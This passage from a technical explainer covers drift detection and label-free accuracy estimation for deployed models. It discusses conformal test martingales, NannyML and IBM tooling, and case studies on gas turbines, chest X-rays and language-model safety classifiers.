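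A conformal test martingale sets the second kind of limit. It works like a bet against the claim that the inputs are familiar. The lender starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new applicant. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. For familiar applicants, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitor runs. The standard version computes each p-value by ranking the applicant against all earlier ones, breaking ties at random.

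All these guarantees require exchangeable inputs, meaning the order of the inputs carries no information. Loan applications often arrive in clusters, such as when a broker submits several similar ones together. Suppose they come in groups of five so alike that the monitor flags all five or none. The average is still 20 flags per batch, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to about 10, and the chance of reaching 34 flags in a clean batch rises from 0.25% to 11%.

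Real streams can break the guarantee. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such a monitor to decide when a forecasting system should adapt faster. The nominal chance of any false alarm was 5%. The monitor gave an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on exchangeable artificial data, but in all 135 runs on recorded data such as electricity use, traffic and weather, with no errors added. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes, since nobody knows whether the recorded streams were stable. But the full system also gave an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial streams without drift, because its own adaptation made the scores dependent.

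The automatic response then did more harm than the false alarms themselves. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the system adapting rapidly, and its error rose to 12 times that of the same system without the monitor. With two other forecasting models, the system failed completely. An alarm should therefore lead to checking the data and collecting a few labels before any retraining.

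A practical safeguard is to set the alarm limit by running the whole monitor on stable data. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) simulated 50 streams without drift, recorded the highest alarm statistic in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. The stable data must resemble real traffic. When Leong applied limits from uniform data to mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common. A lender could replay past months of applications through its monitor, keeping each broker's applications together.

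### What current tools offer

NannyML's software has both parts, but its documentation lists drift detection, including a classifier that separates reference from production data, apart from performance estimation. NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* gives the same warning about unseen regions for CBPE as for PAPE. The steps for CBPE include a test of whether recalibration helps, on three different splits of the reference data, but neither the CBPE nor the PAPE steps include a test of whether production inputs lie inside the reference support.

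IBM's watsonx.governance tracks changes in a model's outputs, accuracy and inputs. According to IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*, the user sets a threshold for each metric and a minimum sample size, and a dashboard shows an alert when a metric crosses its threshold. *Evaluation metrics*, also from IBM, lists feature drift and model quality drift separately. To measure model quality drift, the software trains a second model to predict, without labels, whether each of the first model's predictions is accurate, according to IBM's *wxgov model quality drift metric*.

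An older IBM monitor, described in *Drift metrics*, marks each transaction that it predicts the model got wrong and takes the unmarked share as the estimated accuracy. This resembles counting flagged inputs as wrong, but the marks indicate suspected errors, not missing support. The monitor's own model also has to extrapolate when it receives an applicant aged 25. IBM advises users to label the marked transactions by hand and retrain on them.

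Other libraries each cover half of the task. Hennhöfer and colleagues' Python package, nonconform, adds conformal p-values and Benjamini–Hochberg to existing detectors, including ones already in use, but it is meant for detecting anomalies, not estimating accuracy. A library from the bank BBVA corrupts labelled records in various ways, measures how the model's outputs and accuracy change together, and predicts accuracy in production from the outputs. It works well only if the user knows what kind of shift to expect.

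None of this documentation describes software that excludes unsupported inputs from the estimate and reports the coverage. A team can write that step itself by passing only the unflagged rows of both datasets to the estimator and recording how many rows it excluded.

### Turbines, X-rays and safety classifiers

The gas-turbine study by Potts and colleagues, which had labels for only one turbine, is the closest published example of a combined report for single predictions. Each report includes a trust score, the signals behind it, the number of inputs outside the labelled turbine's range, and a short list of reasons such as "moderate model disagreement". On the labelled turbine, 99% of predictions got a high trust level. On the other turbines, 45% were high, 52% medium and 4% low.

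The score comes from a model that Potts and colleagues fitted to errors on the labelled turbine, using distance, confidence and two measures of uncertainty. The report also includes the number of inputs out of range, but the score does not use it. On the unlabelled turbines, even high-trust predictions had about one input out of range on average, compared with 0.08 on the labelled turbine. An operator who acted only on the trust level would miss these out-of-range inputs. When the operator estimates a whole fleet's error, the range flags should determine which predictions count as covered.

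Hospitals face a similar problem when they use a network trained elsewhere. In Flühmann and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, label-free accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on average for images from the same collection as the training data, and by about five points for images from two other collections. The researchers recommend running shift detection alongside the estimates. They did not measure how the collections differed, so unfamiliar inputs may explain only part of the larger error.

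The cycle from alarm to updated reference data has been tested most fully on safety classifiers, which label exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used small models to estimate, from one such classifier's internal features, how likely each verdict was to be wrong. When too many verdicts look doubtful, an alarm is raised, people or a stronger model label a sample, and the small models are trained on it. The update is deployed only if, on 300 further labelled items, the rates of missed unsafe content and wrongly blocked content are each no more than five percentage points higher than before the drift.

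The experiments simulated drift by gradually mixing in a category of harmful content the small models had not seen. The monitor detected all ten categories, typically once the new material made up 11.5% of the traffic, and gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 clean runs. The update passed the test in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels, and in 87 with as many labels as the data could supply. In the remaining 13, more labels alone could not bring the small models back to standard, and the next step in the procedure is to retrain the classifier itself. The update caught more unsafe content than the old version in only 44 of the 79 episodes where it passed.

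Leong's study of safety classifiers found a failure that could also affect PAPE. The study estimated density ratios with a classifier that separates reference from production data, using the models' internal features. For three of four safety classifiers, the separation was perfect, so every reference record got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. The software gave no warning. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions restored some of the benefit. A team that runs PAPE should check the spread of the weights for every batch, because identical weights can mean either that nothing has changed or that the two datasets no longer overlap.

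### Failures that build up slowly

Some faults never produce a sudden rise in flags. If a group makes up 0.05% of applicants, a reference set of 10,000 records will contain about five of its members. A monitor that measures the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour may flag every member of the group who applies. That adds only one flag to a typical batch, which is too few to trigger an alarm, so the group stays outside the performance estimate for years unless the lender deliberately collects its outcomes.

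False flag rates can also differ widely between groups when the overall rate is 1%. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of familiar applicants and has unusual records. If the monitor flags 10% of the minority and 0.53% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 1%, but half of the false flags fall on the minority. Its members wait longer for a decision if flagged cases go to a loan officer, and the accuracy estimate covers a smaller share of them. The lender should therefore track flags and coverage by group. A separate threshold for each group would even out the flag rates, but it would leave unflagged some minority applicants who have few similar records in the reference data.

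Equal coverage would not make the estimate accurate for each group. Flühmann and colleagues added white bars mostly to X-rays of patients with the disease, so that their network learned to rely on the bars. About 20% of the training images did not follow this pattern. When such images were more common in the test data, every method detected the decline but still overestimated the network's performance. The training data contained plenty of these images, so an input monitor should not flag them, and only labels for that group would reveal the error.

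Unverified inputs can also enter the reference data. Suppose the lender refits its monitor every month to the previous month's applications. In April, the reference data includes the 200 young applicants from March, so new 25-year-olds have close neighbours and pass. CBPE then includes them at 95% confidence and estimates accuracy at 90.5%, before the lender has seen any outcomes for anyone under 40. Late labels create a related risk in retraining. Solozobov warns that records corrupted by fraudsters can enter the training data before anyone discovers the corruption.

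Even verified updates can make a monitor less sensitive. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of new harmful-content categories, introduced one after another. After each successful update, they added the category to the reference mix and reset the alarm limits. In two sequences, a later category raised no alarm because the reference mix already contained so much doubtful material that the new content did not raise the counts. The system labelled cases only after an alarm, so it could not measure whether the missed category did any harm. A lender can guard against this by keeping its original reference data as a second, fixed baseline and by labelling a few random cases every month, even when there is no alarm.
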